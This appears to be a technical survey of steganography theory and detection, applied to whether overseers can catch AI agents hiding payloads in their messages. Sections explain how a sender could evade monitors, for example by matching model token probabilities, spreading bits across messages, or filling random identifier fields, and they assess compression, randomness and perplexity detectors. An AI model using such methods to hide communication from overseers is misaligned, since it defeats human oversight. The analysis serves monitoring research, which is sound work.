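The proof compares the real hiding method with an imaginary one. In both, a key gives every possible message a label, and the sender picks among honest samples according to their labels. In the imaginary method, the labels are truly random, so this choice favours no message over another and the messages sent have exactly the cover distribution. In the real method, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, which imitates a random one and which cryptographers can build from any one-way function. An overseer who could detect payloads could therefore tell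 the pseudorandom function from a random one, which contradicts the assumption that no feasible calculation can.

A better model of honest traffic would not help the overseer in this game, since the overseer already has a perfect one. The theorem is therefore discouraging for anyone trying to build a general detector. But it is about what a capable sender could do and is not evidence that agents do it.

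### Are one-way functions necessary?

The journal version also claims the reverse, that undetectable hiding is impossible unless one-way functions exist. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016), in *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate*, disproved this with a hiding method whose security doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

Berndt (2017), in *New Results on Feasibilities and Limitations of Provable Secure Steganography*, identifies three faults in the original argument, which was meant to turn the sender's hiding program into an efficient cryptographic function. First, the definition doesn't limit how long the hiding program may run. Second, a function should always give the same output for the same input, but this one sometimes returns fresh samples from the source. Third, and hardest to fix, the function needs access to honest messages, and an efficient program to generate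 them may not exist. Berndt thought such a program highly unlikely for natural photographs. Image generators have since made that example less convincing, but the gap in the proof remains.

A real agent could not use the 2016 method. It relies on the sender being able to run for far longer than the overseer, and preparing its pseudorandom tables takes on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) steps for n-bit messages, or about 2¹⁰²⁴ steps for ten-bit messages. Even so, the method shows that a proof that one-way functions don't exist would not be enough to conclude that every payload is detectable.

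Berndt shows that the answer depends on the kind of message when senders have to finish in a feasible time. In one of his examples, every message has a digital signature, and the sender can obtain signed samples but doesn't hold the signing key. A sender who wants to hide many bits per message soon runs out of suitable samples and has to write new messages. Anyone can check the signatures, so the hiding program would have to forge valid ones. If one-way functions exist, there are signature schemes that no efficient program can forge, so efficient hiding at high rates is impossible when messages are signed with such a scheme.

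In this case, the cryptographic result favors the overseer, but it applies only to hiding rates that grow faster than the logarithm of the key's length. Slower hiding remains possible, and the result does not cover an agent that signs its own messages.

### The cost of hiding more bits at once

Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, study a sender who knows only the min-entropy of honest messages and what can be learned by sampling them. To hide w bits per message securely and reliably, this sender needs at least c × 2ʷ samples for each one. The constant c approaches 1/(2e), or about 0.18, as security and reliability approach perfection. The bound is fairly tight, since Dedić and colleagues also give a method that needs about 2ʷ samples.

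A sender who only forwards samples has to keep drawing until one encodes the right payload out of 2ʷ possibilities. Composing a message avoids this wait but may produce a string that no honest agent would send. If only H of the S possible strings are honest messages, a string the sender makes up is honest with probability at most H/S, and an overseer who can recognise honest messages will catch it if it is not.

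For the ten bits that identify a missile site, the method needs about 1,000 samples and the lower bound is about 190. For 40 bits, the method needs about a trillion and the lower bound is about 200 billion. However, these sample counts apply to bits hidden in a single message. A sender who spreads ten bits over ten messages needs only about two samples for each, or 20 in total. The bound therefore limits the rate at which a sender can pass hidden bits, but not the total number. An overseer who monitors how much computing goes into each message might notice a sender who hides many bits in one message, but probably not one who spreads them over many messages.

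Dedić and colleagues assumed that pseudorandom functions exist, and Berndt later proved a similar bound without that assumption. The more important restriction is that the sender must treat the source as a black box that it can only sample. Dedić and colleagues conclude that any large improvement must come from knowing more about the source. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a sender with access to those probabilities knows far more about the source than it could learn from samples.

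### When nobody knows the cover distribution

All of these theorems assume that honest messages have a definite distribution, and most also assume that the overseer knows it. Cachin calls the model's accuracy for real data the crucial issue and admits that a fixed distribution seems somewhat unrealistic, but he doubts that anyone could prove much about security without a formal model. *An Epistemological Approach to Steganography* (2009) argues that the prisoners' problem has an empirical side, and that theorists who exclude it by definition are solving a much simpler problem.

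In *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis*, Böhme (2010) distinguishes artificial sources from empirical ones. A fair coin is artificial because its probabilities define it, so they can't be inaccurate. Photographs are empirical, since people can study many of them and still not know every way neighbouring pixels depend on each other.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that for language models the definition of honest text is circular. To collect a sample of honest text, an overseer has to exclude any text with a payload, which requires the detector the sample was meant to help build. Samples from another model may not help, because normal text varies with the model and its training. Asking a language model whether the text looks suspicious is not enough either, because text with a payload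 can look ordinary and strange wording can be a harmless result of training.

Anwar and colleagues focus mainly on the reasoning a model writes for itself, but the objection applies at least as well to messages between agents. An overseer who sampled the messages in one of the Emergence worlds on the first day would have had a poor idea of what was normal there two weeks later. Anwar and colleagues propose comparing how much a message helps its receiver with how much it helps a similar model that can't decode it. This requires access to the agents as well as their messages.

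Uncertainty about the cover distribution can expose the sender as well as protect them. In *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich write that real hiding systems often fail because they rest on false assumptions about sampling honest messages, and that insufficient knowledge of past states can be catastrophic. Böhme adds that nobody can guarantee security for a sender who doesn't fully control the source, because information about it may leak in ways unknown to the system's designer. Overseers have a similar weakness. In *Kerckhoffs in Prison*, Beneš and Böhme (2024) write that a detector's operator can perform only as well as her knowledge of the sender's choices allows.

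The overseer still has the harder task. A sender can escape detection by matching the overseer's idea of honest traffic, even if that idea is wrong. The overseer can certify from the messages that they contain no payload only if its idea is correct and it has some way of knowing that. If nobody knows the true distribution, the sender runs some risk of getting caught, but the overseer can't certify the messages at all.

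AI agents also weaken one of the usual objections to the theory. Böhme describes hiding systems in which a computer generates the whole message, so the program defines the cover distribution. He considered them mainly theoretical because few people exchanged computer-generated media, and doing so might arouse suspicion. But an overseer expects messages between AI agents to be computer-generated. The model, its settings and the text it has been given determine the probability of every reply, and an overseer who has all three can sample as many replies as needed.

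But that doesn't answer the objection from Anwar and colleagues. If training has led the model to include payloads, the overseer's samples will include them too. The overseer still wouldn't know what an honest model would have written, even with precise knowledge of what this one tends to write.

### Why near-uniform traffic comes closest

Well-compressed traffic comes closest to satisfying the theorems. If every string of a given length is equally likely, the distribution is fully known. Its min-entropy equals the string length, which is the maximum, and a sender can sample from it by flipping coins. In the terms of Dedić and colleagues, H equals S. A string the sender makes up can't fall outside the honest set, so the sender needs no samples and the lower bound no longer applies.

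Böhme considers sources that compress to random bits irrelevant in practice, because people who may send encrypted text openly don't need steganography. But these sources are relevant when an overseer lets agents exchange well-compressed bytes on the understanding that the bytes are only compressed, not encrypted.

Compression doesn't remove the uncertainty about honest messages, though. A compressor can produce nearly uniform output only if it has nearly the right probabilities for what agents say, and nobody knows those probabilities. Suppose a sender feeds encrypted bits to the decoder of an ideal variable-length code. The resulting messages follow the compressor's probabilities, while honest messages follow the true ones. The relative entropy between the two is exactly the average number of bits the compressor wastes on an honest message. If it wastes one bit per message, an overseer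 who allows no false alarms will miss at least 50% of such senders after one message, but that minimum drops to about 0.1% after ten independent messages.

Nobody can calculate the waste directly, but an overseer can put a lower limit on it by finding a better compressor. If the new compressor shortens honest messages by another bit on average, the original wasted at least one bit on average, and D for this sender is at least one. Failing to find a better compressor is much weaker evidence that the waste is small, since the sender, or someone with a better model, might still know of one.

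## How many hidden bits can a random-looking channel carry?

How much a sender can hide without getting caught depends on how closely its messages match honest ones. The number of hidden bits can grow in proportion to the traffic if the match is exact. But if the match is slightly off, every message adds a little evidence, so the sender has to hide less per message as the traffic grows.

### When the match is exact

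In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin derive the capacity of a channel on which altered messages have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, so Cachin's D is zero. Capacity here means the highest number of hidden bits per symbol that the receiver can read almost without error when messages are long. They assume that honest symbols are independent draws from a known distribution.

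If the sender can write anything and the overseer only reads, the capacity equals the entropy of honest messages. For the sensor described earlier, that is 0.469 bits per symbol, or about 469 bits in a 1,000-symbol message. For uniformly random strings, the capacity is one hidden bit per bit sent.

Some senders, such as an agent forwarding a file, may be able to change only a small part of what they send. Suppose a sender receives a long string of fair coin flips and may change at most 5% of them. The capacity is 0.286 bits per flip, so about 50 changes in 1,000 flips can carry roughly 286 bits. The payload is larger than the number of changes because the choice of which flips to change carries information.

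This sender loses no capacity by staying hidden, because a fair sequence with some flips changed at random is still a fair sequence. Changing 5% of the sensor's readings at random, however, would cut the share of 1s from 90% to 86%, which an overseer could notice. To keep the share at 90%, the sender has to change equal numbers of 1s and 0s, which lowers the capacity from 0.286 to about 0.246 bits per symbol. Wang and Moulin prove that staying hidden never reduces capacity when the source is uniform and the limit on changes treats all symbols alike.

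A sender may not need to know the honest distribution to hide a payload. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2011) gives an example in which honest symbols are independent and the sender draws the pair "ab". The pair "ba" was equally likely, whatever the probabilities of a and b, so the sender can use the next payload bit to choose which of the two to send. The pair "aa" is the same in either order, so the sender sends it unchanged and it carries no payload.

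Pairs waste most of the available capacity. Only 18% of the sensor's pairs contain two different symbols, so 1,000 readings would carry about 90 hidden bits on average. Ryabko and Ryabko do much better by treating the whole block in the same way. If a block has 100 zeros, about 2⁴⁶⁴ orderings are equally likely, and the choice among them can carry at least 462 bits on average. Most of the shortfall from the full 469 bits comes from variation in the number of zeros, which the sender must not change. The hidden rate approaches the entropy as blocks get longer. The method also works if each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones, provided the sender knows that limit.

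The two agents need no shared key for this if the payload already looks random. Anyone who knows the method can extract the hidden bits, but applying it to an honest message also yields random-looking bits, so an overseer could extract a payload without recognizing it as one. The sender may still need a key to encrypt the payload so that it looks random, but that key could belong to someone other than the receiving agent. Proving that two agents share no secret therefore doesn't prove that no payload passed between them.

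Ryabko and Ryabko also found a limit that favours the overseer. Suppose honest agents use only half of all n-bit strings, each equally often, and no pattern determines which half. The entropy is n − 1 bits, almost the maximum. But the length of a perfectly secure program that hides a fixed fraction of a bit per symbol would grow exponentially with n, because the program would have to contain so much information about the permitted strings. For 100-bit strings, a full description of the permitted half would take about 10³⁰ bits.

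They think natural text and photographs may be like this. The argument is weaker for text from AI agents, because the honest messages come from a language model, which is a program of manageable size that describes their distribution.

### Couplings of payloads and messages

A coupling is a table of joint probabilities whose row and column totals are fixed in advance. Suppose the payload is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and honest agents end their reports with "done" 75% of the time and "finished" 25% of the time. One possible coupling is as follows.

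| | "done" | "finished" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload is 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Payload is 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

A sender who follows this table writes "done" for a 0 and tosses a coin to choose between "done" and "finished" for a 1. The overseer sees only the column totals, which exactly match the word frequencies of an honest sender. A receiver who reads "finished" knows that the payload is 1, while "done" makes 0 twice as likely as 1.

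The sender could also ignore the payload and use the honest frequencies in both rows (0.375 and 0.125). That is also a coupling, but the receiver would learn nothing from it. The information conveyed is the entropy of the row totals plus the entropy of the column totals, minus the entropy of the four cells. Since the totals are fixed, the receiver learns most when the entropy of the cells is as low as possible. A table that achieves this is called a minimum-entropy coupling. The table above is one, and its cells have an entropy of 1.5 bits, so it conveys 1 + 0.811 − 1.5 = 0.311 bits per report.

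A longer payload can use the remaining capacity. With a two-bit payload, the sender could write "finished" for one of the four values and "done" for the other three. Each report would then convey 0.811 bits, the full entropy of the word choice, and later reports could convey the rest of the payload.

*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) credits de Witt and colleagues with showing in 2023 that a hiding method is perfectly secure if and only if a coupling describes it, and that the most efficient perfectly secure methods correspond to minimum-entropy couplings.

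*Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) describes finding a minimum-entropy coupling as strongly NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for every case probably doesn't exist. This difficulty gives an overseer little protection. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota et al., 2024) cites a fast method that always comes within about 0.53 bits of the minimum, but even this method is too slow for distributions as large as all the texts a language model might write.

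The problem is trivial when messages are uniformly random. If honest messages are random n-bit strings and the payload is n encrypted bits, the table pairs each payload with a different string, and the message carries all n bits. The difficulty comes from matching uneven probabilities, and good compression makes them nearly even.

### The square root law

Most hiding methods do not match honest messages exactly. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023) write in *Information Forensics and Security* that every practical method for hiding data in digital media is imperfect, because nobody knows the true distribution of such media perfectly.

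Suppose a sender hides its payload by forcing some fair coin flips to land heads. Forcing 20% of them produces the 60/40 coin, and forcing fewer produces a coin closer to fair.

| Share of flips forced | Resulting coin | Relative entropy per flip |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60/40 | 0.029 bits |
| 10% | 55/45 | 0.0072 bits |
| 2% | 51/49 | 0.00029 bits |

The evidence per flip grows with the square of the hidden rate, r, so if the sender cuts the rate to a tenth, the evidence falls to a hundredth. Each head makes a payload slightly more likely and each tail makes it slightly less likely, by an amount roughly proportional to r. These shifts nearly cancel because heads and tails are almost equally common. What remains comes from a surplus of heads that is also proportional to r, so the net evidence is proportional to r × r.

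Over n independent messages, the total evidence is therefore proportional to n × r², while the total payload is proportional to n × r. To keep the evidence from growing with n, the sender has to make r proportional to 1/√n, so the payload grows only in proportion to √n.

For example, suppose a sender can safely hide 100 bits in 10,000 messages, or 0.01 bits per message. If the traffic grows to 1,000,000 messages and the sender keeps the same rate, it will hide 10,000 bits but leave 100 times as much evidence. To leave no more evidence than before, it has to cut the rate to 0.001 bits per message, for a total of 1,000 bits. A sender whose messages exactly match the distribution of ordinary traffic can keep the original rate without leaving more evidence.

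| Messages | Safe total with an imperfect match | Safe total with an exact match at 0.01 bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

We can also see this from how much honest traffic varies by chance. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50 in 10,000 fair coin flips and 500 in 1,000,000. So 100 times as much traffic gives a sender only ten times as much random variation to hide in.

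Under the law, an overseer benefits from keeping old messages and testing them together. But the law doesn't limit the total payload, and small secrets get through quickly. At the rate in the table, sending the ten bits that identify a missile site would take only 100 messages.

### How far to trust the law

*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports that results from four detection methods, tested over a range of payload and cover sizes, closely followed the law. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, calls it a robust rule of thumb for imperfect methods. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) overstates the law's scope by calling it valid for any hiding method, since it does not apply to methods that match the cover distribution exactly.

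The law describes how the safe payload grows but doesn't give its size. *Fisher Information Determines Capacity of ε-Secure Steganography* (Filler and Fridrich, 2009) relates the missing constant to Fisher information, which measures how quickly a distribution changes as the sender begins to alter messages. The faster it changes, the less the sender can hide. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) also warns against using the law as it stands, because a plain image can hide much less than a heavily textured one. Likewise, 10,000 nearly identical status reports probably have less room for a payload than 10,000 varied ones.

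The law limits the number of changes, and each change can carry more than one bit. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender who can safely alter about √n symbols can hide on the order of √n × log n bits if the messages arrive without noise. There are about 2⁸⁰⁰ ways to choose 100 positions out of 10,000, so the choice of positions alone could carry about 800 bits. Choosing 1,000 positions out of 1,000,000 could carry about 11,400 bits, so ten times as many changes could carry about 14 times as many bits. An overseer who estimates that at most 100 symbols have changed should therefore not conclude that at most 100 bits got through.

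### Covert communication over noisy channels

Radio engineers have found the same law for a sender who tries to avoid detection by making a transmission pass for background noise. In *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels*, Bloch (2015) considers a sender who either stays silent or occasionally sends a signal, while the receiver and the overseer each listen through a separate noisy channel.

Bloch proves that the evidence grows with the square of the share of signals for any source of this kind, as long as the signals are rare and never produce something that silence could not. The overseer's false alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least 1 − √D, where D is the total relative entropy, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). Blind guessing gives a sum of 1. In the coin example, a sender who wants to keep the sum above 0.9 can force about 14 flips in 10,000, or about 141 in 1,000,000.

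The safe payload over n uses of the channel depends on what the overseer and the receiver can see.

| What happens when the sender transmits | Growth of the safe payload |
|---|---|
| The overseer sometimes sees something that silence never produces | No safe payload |
| The overseer sees only a shift in frequencies, and the receiver can't be sure which symbols were signals | √n |
| The overseer sees only a shift in frequencies, but the receiver can identify some signals with certainty | √n × log n |
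| The overseer sees no difference, but the receiver does | n |

A strict message format can put some senders in the top row, because a single string that breaks it exposes them. The bottom row is again the exact match.

Earlier methods needed a shared key of about √n × log n bits, which Bloch reduces to about √n. The sender and receiver need no key if the receiver's channel is better than the overseer's in a precise sense. Agents on an ordinary network usually receive exactly what the overseer sees, so this advantage would have to come from something else, such as files that only the agents have read.

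Bloch also mentions work on beating the square root law, which senders may be able to do if the overseer doesn't know the channel's statistics precisely or doesn't know when they might transmit. Overseers of agents often have both problems, since they know the honest distribution only roughly and a payload could appear at any point in months of traffic.

### The coin-flip channel

Craver, Li and Yu, in *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, study a channel that carries only random bits. Their practical example is a video call with an animated background, such as falling rain, in which random numbers set the position of each drop. If the sender replaces those numbers with encrypted data, the rain looks the same, and a receiver who can work out the numbers from the picture can recover hundreds of bits per second.

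The sender may transmit any bits that no feasible test can distinguish from fair coin flips. An overseer who only reads the bits cannot detect a properly encrypted payload. Craver and colleagues therefore ask what an overseer can achieve by changing a small fraction of them.

If the agents already share a key, the overseer achieves little by changing flips. The agents can add error correction, which is extra data that lets the receiver repair damage, and encrypt it along with the payload so that the overseer can't tell which flips to target. By Wang and Moulin's formula, the capacity falls from 1 bit per flip to 0.919 if the overseer changes 1% of the flips at random, and to 0.531 if the overseer changes 10%.

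Agents without a shared key are in a much weaker position. They could try to agree on one over the channel, but a single wrong bit ruins the data they need to exchange, and ordinary error correction would create a pattern the overseer could recognise. Craver and colleagues conclude that an overseer who can add even modest noise can generally prevent the exchange.

Their argument is geometric. If there is no secret, the overseer knows which strings decode to each possible payload. To look exactly like fair coin flips, the sender has to choose with equal probability among all the strings that decode to its payload. Ordinary error correction would use a string in the middle of that group, where a few errors do no harm. But when the strings are long, almost all of them are near the edge of their group, just as 99.4% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball is in the outer 5% of its radius. An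 overseer who knows the method can therefore usually change the payload by flipping one or two well-chosen bits.

This is consistent with Ryabko and Ryabko, whose agents need no shared key because their messages always arrive intact. It gives an active overseer an advantage over a passive one, although changing bits in compressed messages also damages honest messages.

The result has important limits. The overseer has to add noise continually, because the agents can communicate easily after a single successful exchange. The proof covers only exactly uniform strings. Craver and colleagues leave open whether agents could do better with strings that merely pass every feasible test, which would be enough to evade any real overseer. AI agents may also share a secret from the start, for example if they are copies of one model that have read the same private files.

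### Which limit applies to compressed agent traffic?

Some messages contain fields that are random by design, such as one-time identifiers, and encrypted bits can easily match the distribution of these fields exactly. An agent that is supposed to send a random 128-bit identifier can send 128 encrypted bits instead, and 1,000 identifiers can carry 128,000 hidden bits without leaving any more evidence than one identifier would.

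Compressed content is a less clear case because it is only close to uniformly distributed. Suppose a sender replaces a few compressed messages with encrypted strings of the same kind. If honest agents might occasionally have sent the same strings, the square root law limits how many messages the sender can safely replace, but each replacement may carry hundreds of bits. If 100 replacements in 10,000 messages are safe and each carries 500 bits, the payload is 50,000 bits, or about 6,000 characters of plain text.

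Whether a sender can fully avoid the square root law depends on how well it knows the distribution of honest traffic. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that perfectly secure methods are unlikely ever to exist for complex sources such as digital media, but *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt". Some models of hiding allow the payload to grow in proportion to the traffic, and the disagreement seems to be over which methods are realistic.

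For AI agents, proportional growth is fairly realistic. An agent writes its own messages, so it doesn't have to disguise changes to somebody else's. If it has access to the model's token probabilities, it could match the model's usual output exactly; otherwise it would have to estimate the distribution, and its errors would add up as the law predicts.

An overseer should assume that the number of hidden bits can grow in proportion to the traffic, up to the full entropy of the messages, unless there is evidence of a lower limit. Rerunning the sender may considerably reduce that number, but compression alone does not.

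Researchers could test how closely a sender matches honest messages by planting payloads in compressed messages from agents whose honest behaviour they control. They would keep the rate of hidden bits fixed and test larger and larger batches. If detection became almost certain as the batches grew, the match would be imperfect, and the results would show roughly how many bits a sender could safely hide at each level of traffic. The finding would apply only to the hiding method tested, because a more capable sender might match honest messages better.

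If detection did no better than guessing, the reason could be that the sender's messages had exactly the same probabilities as those of honest agents, or that the detector was poor. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) gives a capacity formula that can account for any particular detector, and a weak detector lets more hidden bits through than the best possible one. To show that the match was exact, researchers would have to examine how the sender produced its messages and compare its probabilities with those of honest agents.

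## Can compression and randomness tests expose a payload?

An overseer rarely knows the exact probabilities of honest messages, but some general-purpose tests need little of this knowledge. The overseer can compress a message, count its 1s and 0s, or have a language model score how predictable it is, and then investigate anything unusual. Researchers have caught hidden channels in network traffic this way, but well-compressed messages have very little of the structure that hidden channels disturb in that traffic.

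### Using a compressor as a detector

A compression program such as gzip shortens data mainly by finding repetition. If an overseer compresses many honest messages of the same kind, most of the results will fall within some range of lengths, and a message whose compressed length is above or below that range is suspicious. An encrypted payload contains no repetition, so inserting one makes ordinary text harder to compress. A payload in a rigid code can make a message more regular than honest ones, and therefore easier to compress.

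The overseer can also compress a message together with known-good traffic. Let C(x) be the compressed length of x, and C(xy) the compressed length of x followed by y. If x is a sample of good traffic and y is a new message, then C(xy) − C(x) is the compressed length that y adds once the compressor has processed the sample. A large difference means y has little in common with normal traffic.

Normalized compression distance turns this into a score between 0 and about 1:

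NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two status reports each compress to 1,000 bytes. If they compress to 1,300 bytes together, the distance is 0.3, because most of the second report repeats material from the first. If they compress to 2,000 bytes together, the distance is 1, and the compressor has detected nothing in common, though a different compressor might. Gzip detects only exact repeats within the last 32 kilobytes, so it encodes a reworded sentence as mostly new.

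### Hidden messages in the timing of packets

Some of the best evidence for these tests comes from covert timing channels, in which a sender encodes a message in the timing of network packets rather than in their contents. In *IP Covert Timing Channels*, Cabuk, Brodley and Shields built a simple one and tried to detect it. The sender divides time into short intervals, sending a packet during an interval to signal 1 and sending nothing to signal 0. The gaps between packets therefore cluster around multiples of the interval length, whereas the gaps in most ordinary traffic vary much more.

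In his doctoral thesis, *Network covert channels*, Cabuk tested a compression detector on a channel between Purdue and Georgetown universities that hid data in the gaps between packets. He rounded each gap to two significant digits, wrote 2,000 gaps out as text, compressed the text with gzip and divided the original length by the compressed length. When the channel used intervals of 0.06 seconds, this ratio averaged 6.76, compared with 3.27 for ordinary web traffic.

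Cabuk set the detection threshold two standard deviations above the average score of ten recordings of legitimate traffic. He then tested the detector on ten other recordings and on the hidden channel, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

| Honest traffic | False alarms | Missed, 0.04 s intervals | Missed, 0.06 s intervals | Missed, 0.08 s intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
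| File transfer | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UDP | 9% | 63% | 2% | 0% |

The detector looks for regular gaps between packets, so it did worse on UDP, a protocol that sends packets as soon as they are ready, because the gaps in honest UDP traffic are often regular too. It also did worse when the sender mixed the channel with honest traffic. It caught every channel in which a quarter of the gaps came from web traffic, but missed between 74% and 95% when the share rose to half. Cabuk could recover some of these by testing one stretch of traffic at a time, but the right length of stretch depends on the length of the hidden message, which an overseer doesn't know. The false alarm rates are rough because there were only 20 recordings of each kind of traffic.

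In *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, Gianvecchio and Wang (2007) replaced the compressor with two direct estimates of entropy. Their entropy test sorts the gaps between packets into 65,536 bins, chosen so that honest traffic fills them evenly, and measures how evenly a sample fills them. Their second test estimates conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next gap given the previous ones. It uses only five bins so that patterns are more likely to recur. But a long pattern may still occur only once in a short sample, which makes the gap that follows it look perfectly predictable. Gianvecchio and Wang correct for this by adding the entropy of a single gap, multiplied by the share of patterns that occur only once.

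They tried both tests on three hidden channels, using samples of 2,000 packets and setting each test's threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. One channel was Cabuk's, and another reused gaps recorded from honest traffic in a new order. The third was a keyboard device that leaked what a person typed by delaying keystrokes by up to 20 milliseconds. For comparison, they ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples come from the same distribution.

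| Hidden channel | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Entropy test | Conditional entropy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 100% caught | 100% caught | 100% caught |
| Recorded gaps in a new order | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| Small keystroke delays | 1% | 100% | 4% |

An overseer who ran both entropy tests would have caught all three channels, with a false alarm rate of up to 2%. The middle row is the most relevant to dense messages. The reordered gaps had the right frequencies but lacked the usual links between one gap and the next, so the conditional test caught the channel for being too random. It averaged 2.22 bits per gap, close to the maximum of log₂ 5 = 2.32, while honest web traffic averaged 1.96.

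This works only if events in honest traffic depend on one another in ways that a hidden channel would disrupt. In a footnote, Gianvecchio and Wang say that hidden channels need not affect entropy when honest events are independent draws from one distribution. Reordering such events, as Ryabko and Ryabko's method does, produces an equally likely sequence. The bits of a well-compressed message are close to independent flips of a fair coin, so they nearly meet the footnote's condition.

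### Randomness tests, and a firewall that used one in reverse

Engineers check random number generators with suites of statistical tests, such as the 15-test suite from NIST, the US standards agency. The simplest test counts 1s. A thousand fair bits should contain about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 600 would be a clear failure. Other tests examine the lengths of runs, repeated patterns or how far the bits can be compressed. At the usual threshold of 1% per test, a perfect generator would fail at least one of 15 independent tests about 14% of the time. An overseer who ran the whole suite on every message would therefore need a stricter threshold.

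Compression and randomness tests look for departures from randomness, and a properly encrypted payload has none that anyone can feasibly find. Ordinary compressed files often have detectable ones, because they contain headers and some leftover redundancy. A sender who replaced compressed data with encrypted data might therefore score better on these tests than an honest agent.

An overseer could instead flag messages that look too random. China's national firewall began doing this in November 2021 to block censorship-evading tools that encrypt every byte they send. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) worked out the rule by sending test data from China to servers in the United States and recording which connections failed. In one experiment, they sent a single byte repeated 100 times, and did this for all 256 bytes.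 The firewall blocked 40 of them, all with exactly four 1s among their eight bits. It did not block the other 30 bytes with four 1s, which are printable characters such as letters and punctuation marks.

Further tests showed that the firewall examined only the first packet of data that the client sent. It let the connection through if any of these conditions held:

- the bytes contained, on average, at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 1s each;
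- the first six bytes were printable characters;
- more than half of all the bytes were printable;
- more than 20 printable bytes came in a row;
- the opening bytes matched TLS or HTTP, the protocols that carry most web traffic.

Traffic that met none of the exemptions could be blocked. The rule is crude, but it catches random data well. In a random 50-byte packet, the average number of 1s per byte has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the first exemption would exempt only about 0.3% of such packets.

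To estimate the collateral damage, Wu and colleagues applied the rule to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder without blocking any. It flagged about 0.6% of them. Few of these can have come from censorship-evading tools, because the same opening bytes kept recurring, and random bytes would hardly ever repeat. One six-byte opening accounted for 5% of the flagged connections.

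A false alarm rate of 0.6% is still high for a rare target. Suppose one connection in 10,000 uses a forbidden tool and the rule catches every one. Among a million connections, it would flag 100 correctly and about 6,000 wrongly. The firewall reduced wrongful blocking by applying the rule only to certain data centres and blocking only about 26% of the connections that matched. According to a talk of the same title by GFW Report, a group that studies the firewall, this blocking ended on 15 March 2023.

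The firewall acted much like the warden Cachin imagined, who bans random-looking letters outright. Its rule flagged so little honest traffic only because most internet connections begin with something readable. If agents are allowed to exchange compressed bytes without a readable header, the same rule will flag nearly every honest message. The rule can therefore enforce a ban on dense messages but can't identify which of them carry payloads.

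### Scoring text with a language model

For text, an overseer can use a language model in place of gzip. The model gives each token a probability p based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average of log₂(1/p), so if every token has a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. An entropy coder using the same model would need log₂ 8 = 3 bits per token. A perplexity filter is therefore a compression test with a much better compressor, because the model can give normal phrasing a high probability even when no words repeat.

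In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an intruder who controls the server running a language model and smuggles out the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) inside its replies. The company could train a reference model on harmless replies and flag any message with unusually high perplexity under that model. Rinberg and colleagues consider this a first defence that needs few resources and works better than searching for suspicious patterns such as long strings of digits. But they write that it leaves a substantial gap, because a capable adversary can hide data in text with normal perplexity.

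Perplexity filters can also flag messages that hide nothing. A model trained on ordinary English would assign very high perplexity to a phrase such as "mouthless action-change" from the Emergence worlds, whether or not it hid a payload. Retraining the model on the agents' shorthand would be circular in the way Anwar and colleagues describe, since the training messages might already contain payloads.

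Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, gives a theoretical reason to expect that payloads leave a trace. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose that a language model rewrites a text M₁ as M₂, keeping its meaning and adding a payload P. Shportko's main result is

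K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n),

where the last term is a small allowance that grows with the logarithm of the combined length, n. The intuition is that M₂ has to contain enough information to recover both the original content and the payload. The two lengths add up only if the payload is unrelated to the text, as an encrypted payload would be.

Nobody can compute K, so Shportko substituted Binoculars, a ratio of perplexities that other researchers designed to recognise machine-written text. In a preliminary experiment with one hiding method and 300 samples, the scores of texts with and without payloads differed significantly (t = 5.11, p < 10⁻⁶).

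A paired t statistic of 5.11 over 300 pairs shows that the average score moved, but not that the score is a good detector. Dividing 5.11 by √300 gives the average difference, which is about 0.3 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, the score moved in the expected direction in about 62% of pairs, against 50% by chance. An overseer would usually have a harder task, because they would have only the suspicious text and no clean version to compare it with.

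### What happens when honest messages are already dense

In the notation of Anderson and Petitcolas, the rule that a random-looking payload adds its entropy to that of the message is

H(S) = H(C) + H(E),

where C is the original message, E the payload and S the result. The rule requires enough room in the message for everything in C and E together. If there is room, the total rises by the size of the payload, which a compression test may detect.

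Anderson and Petitcolas identify two ways for a sender to avoid this. The sender can make the payload much smaller than the overseer's uncertainty about H(C), or remove some information from C to make room for E, which leaves the total unchanged. The second way is a particular problem with dense messages because it is the sender's only option.

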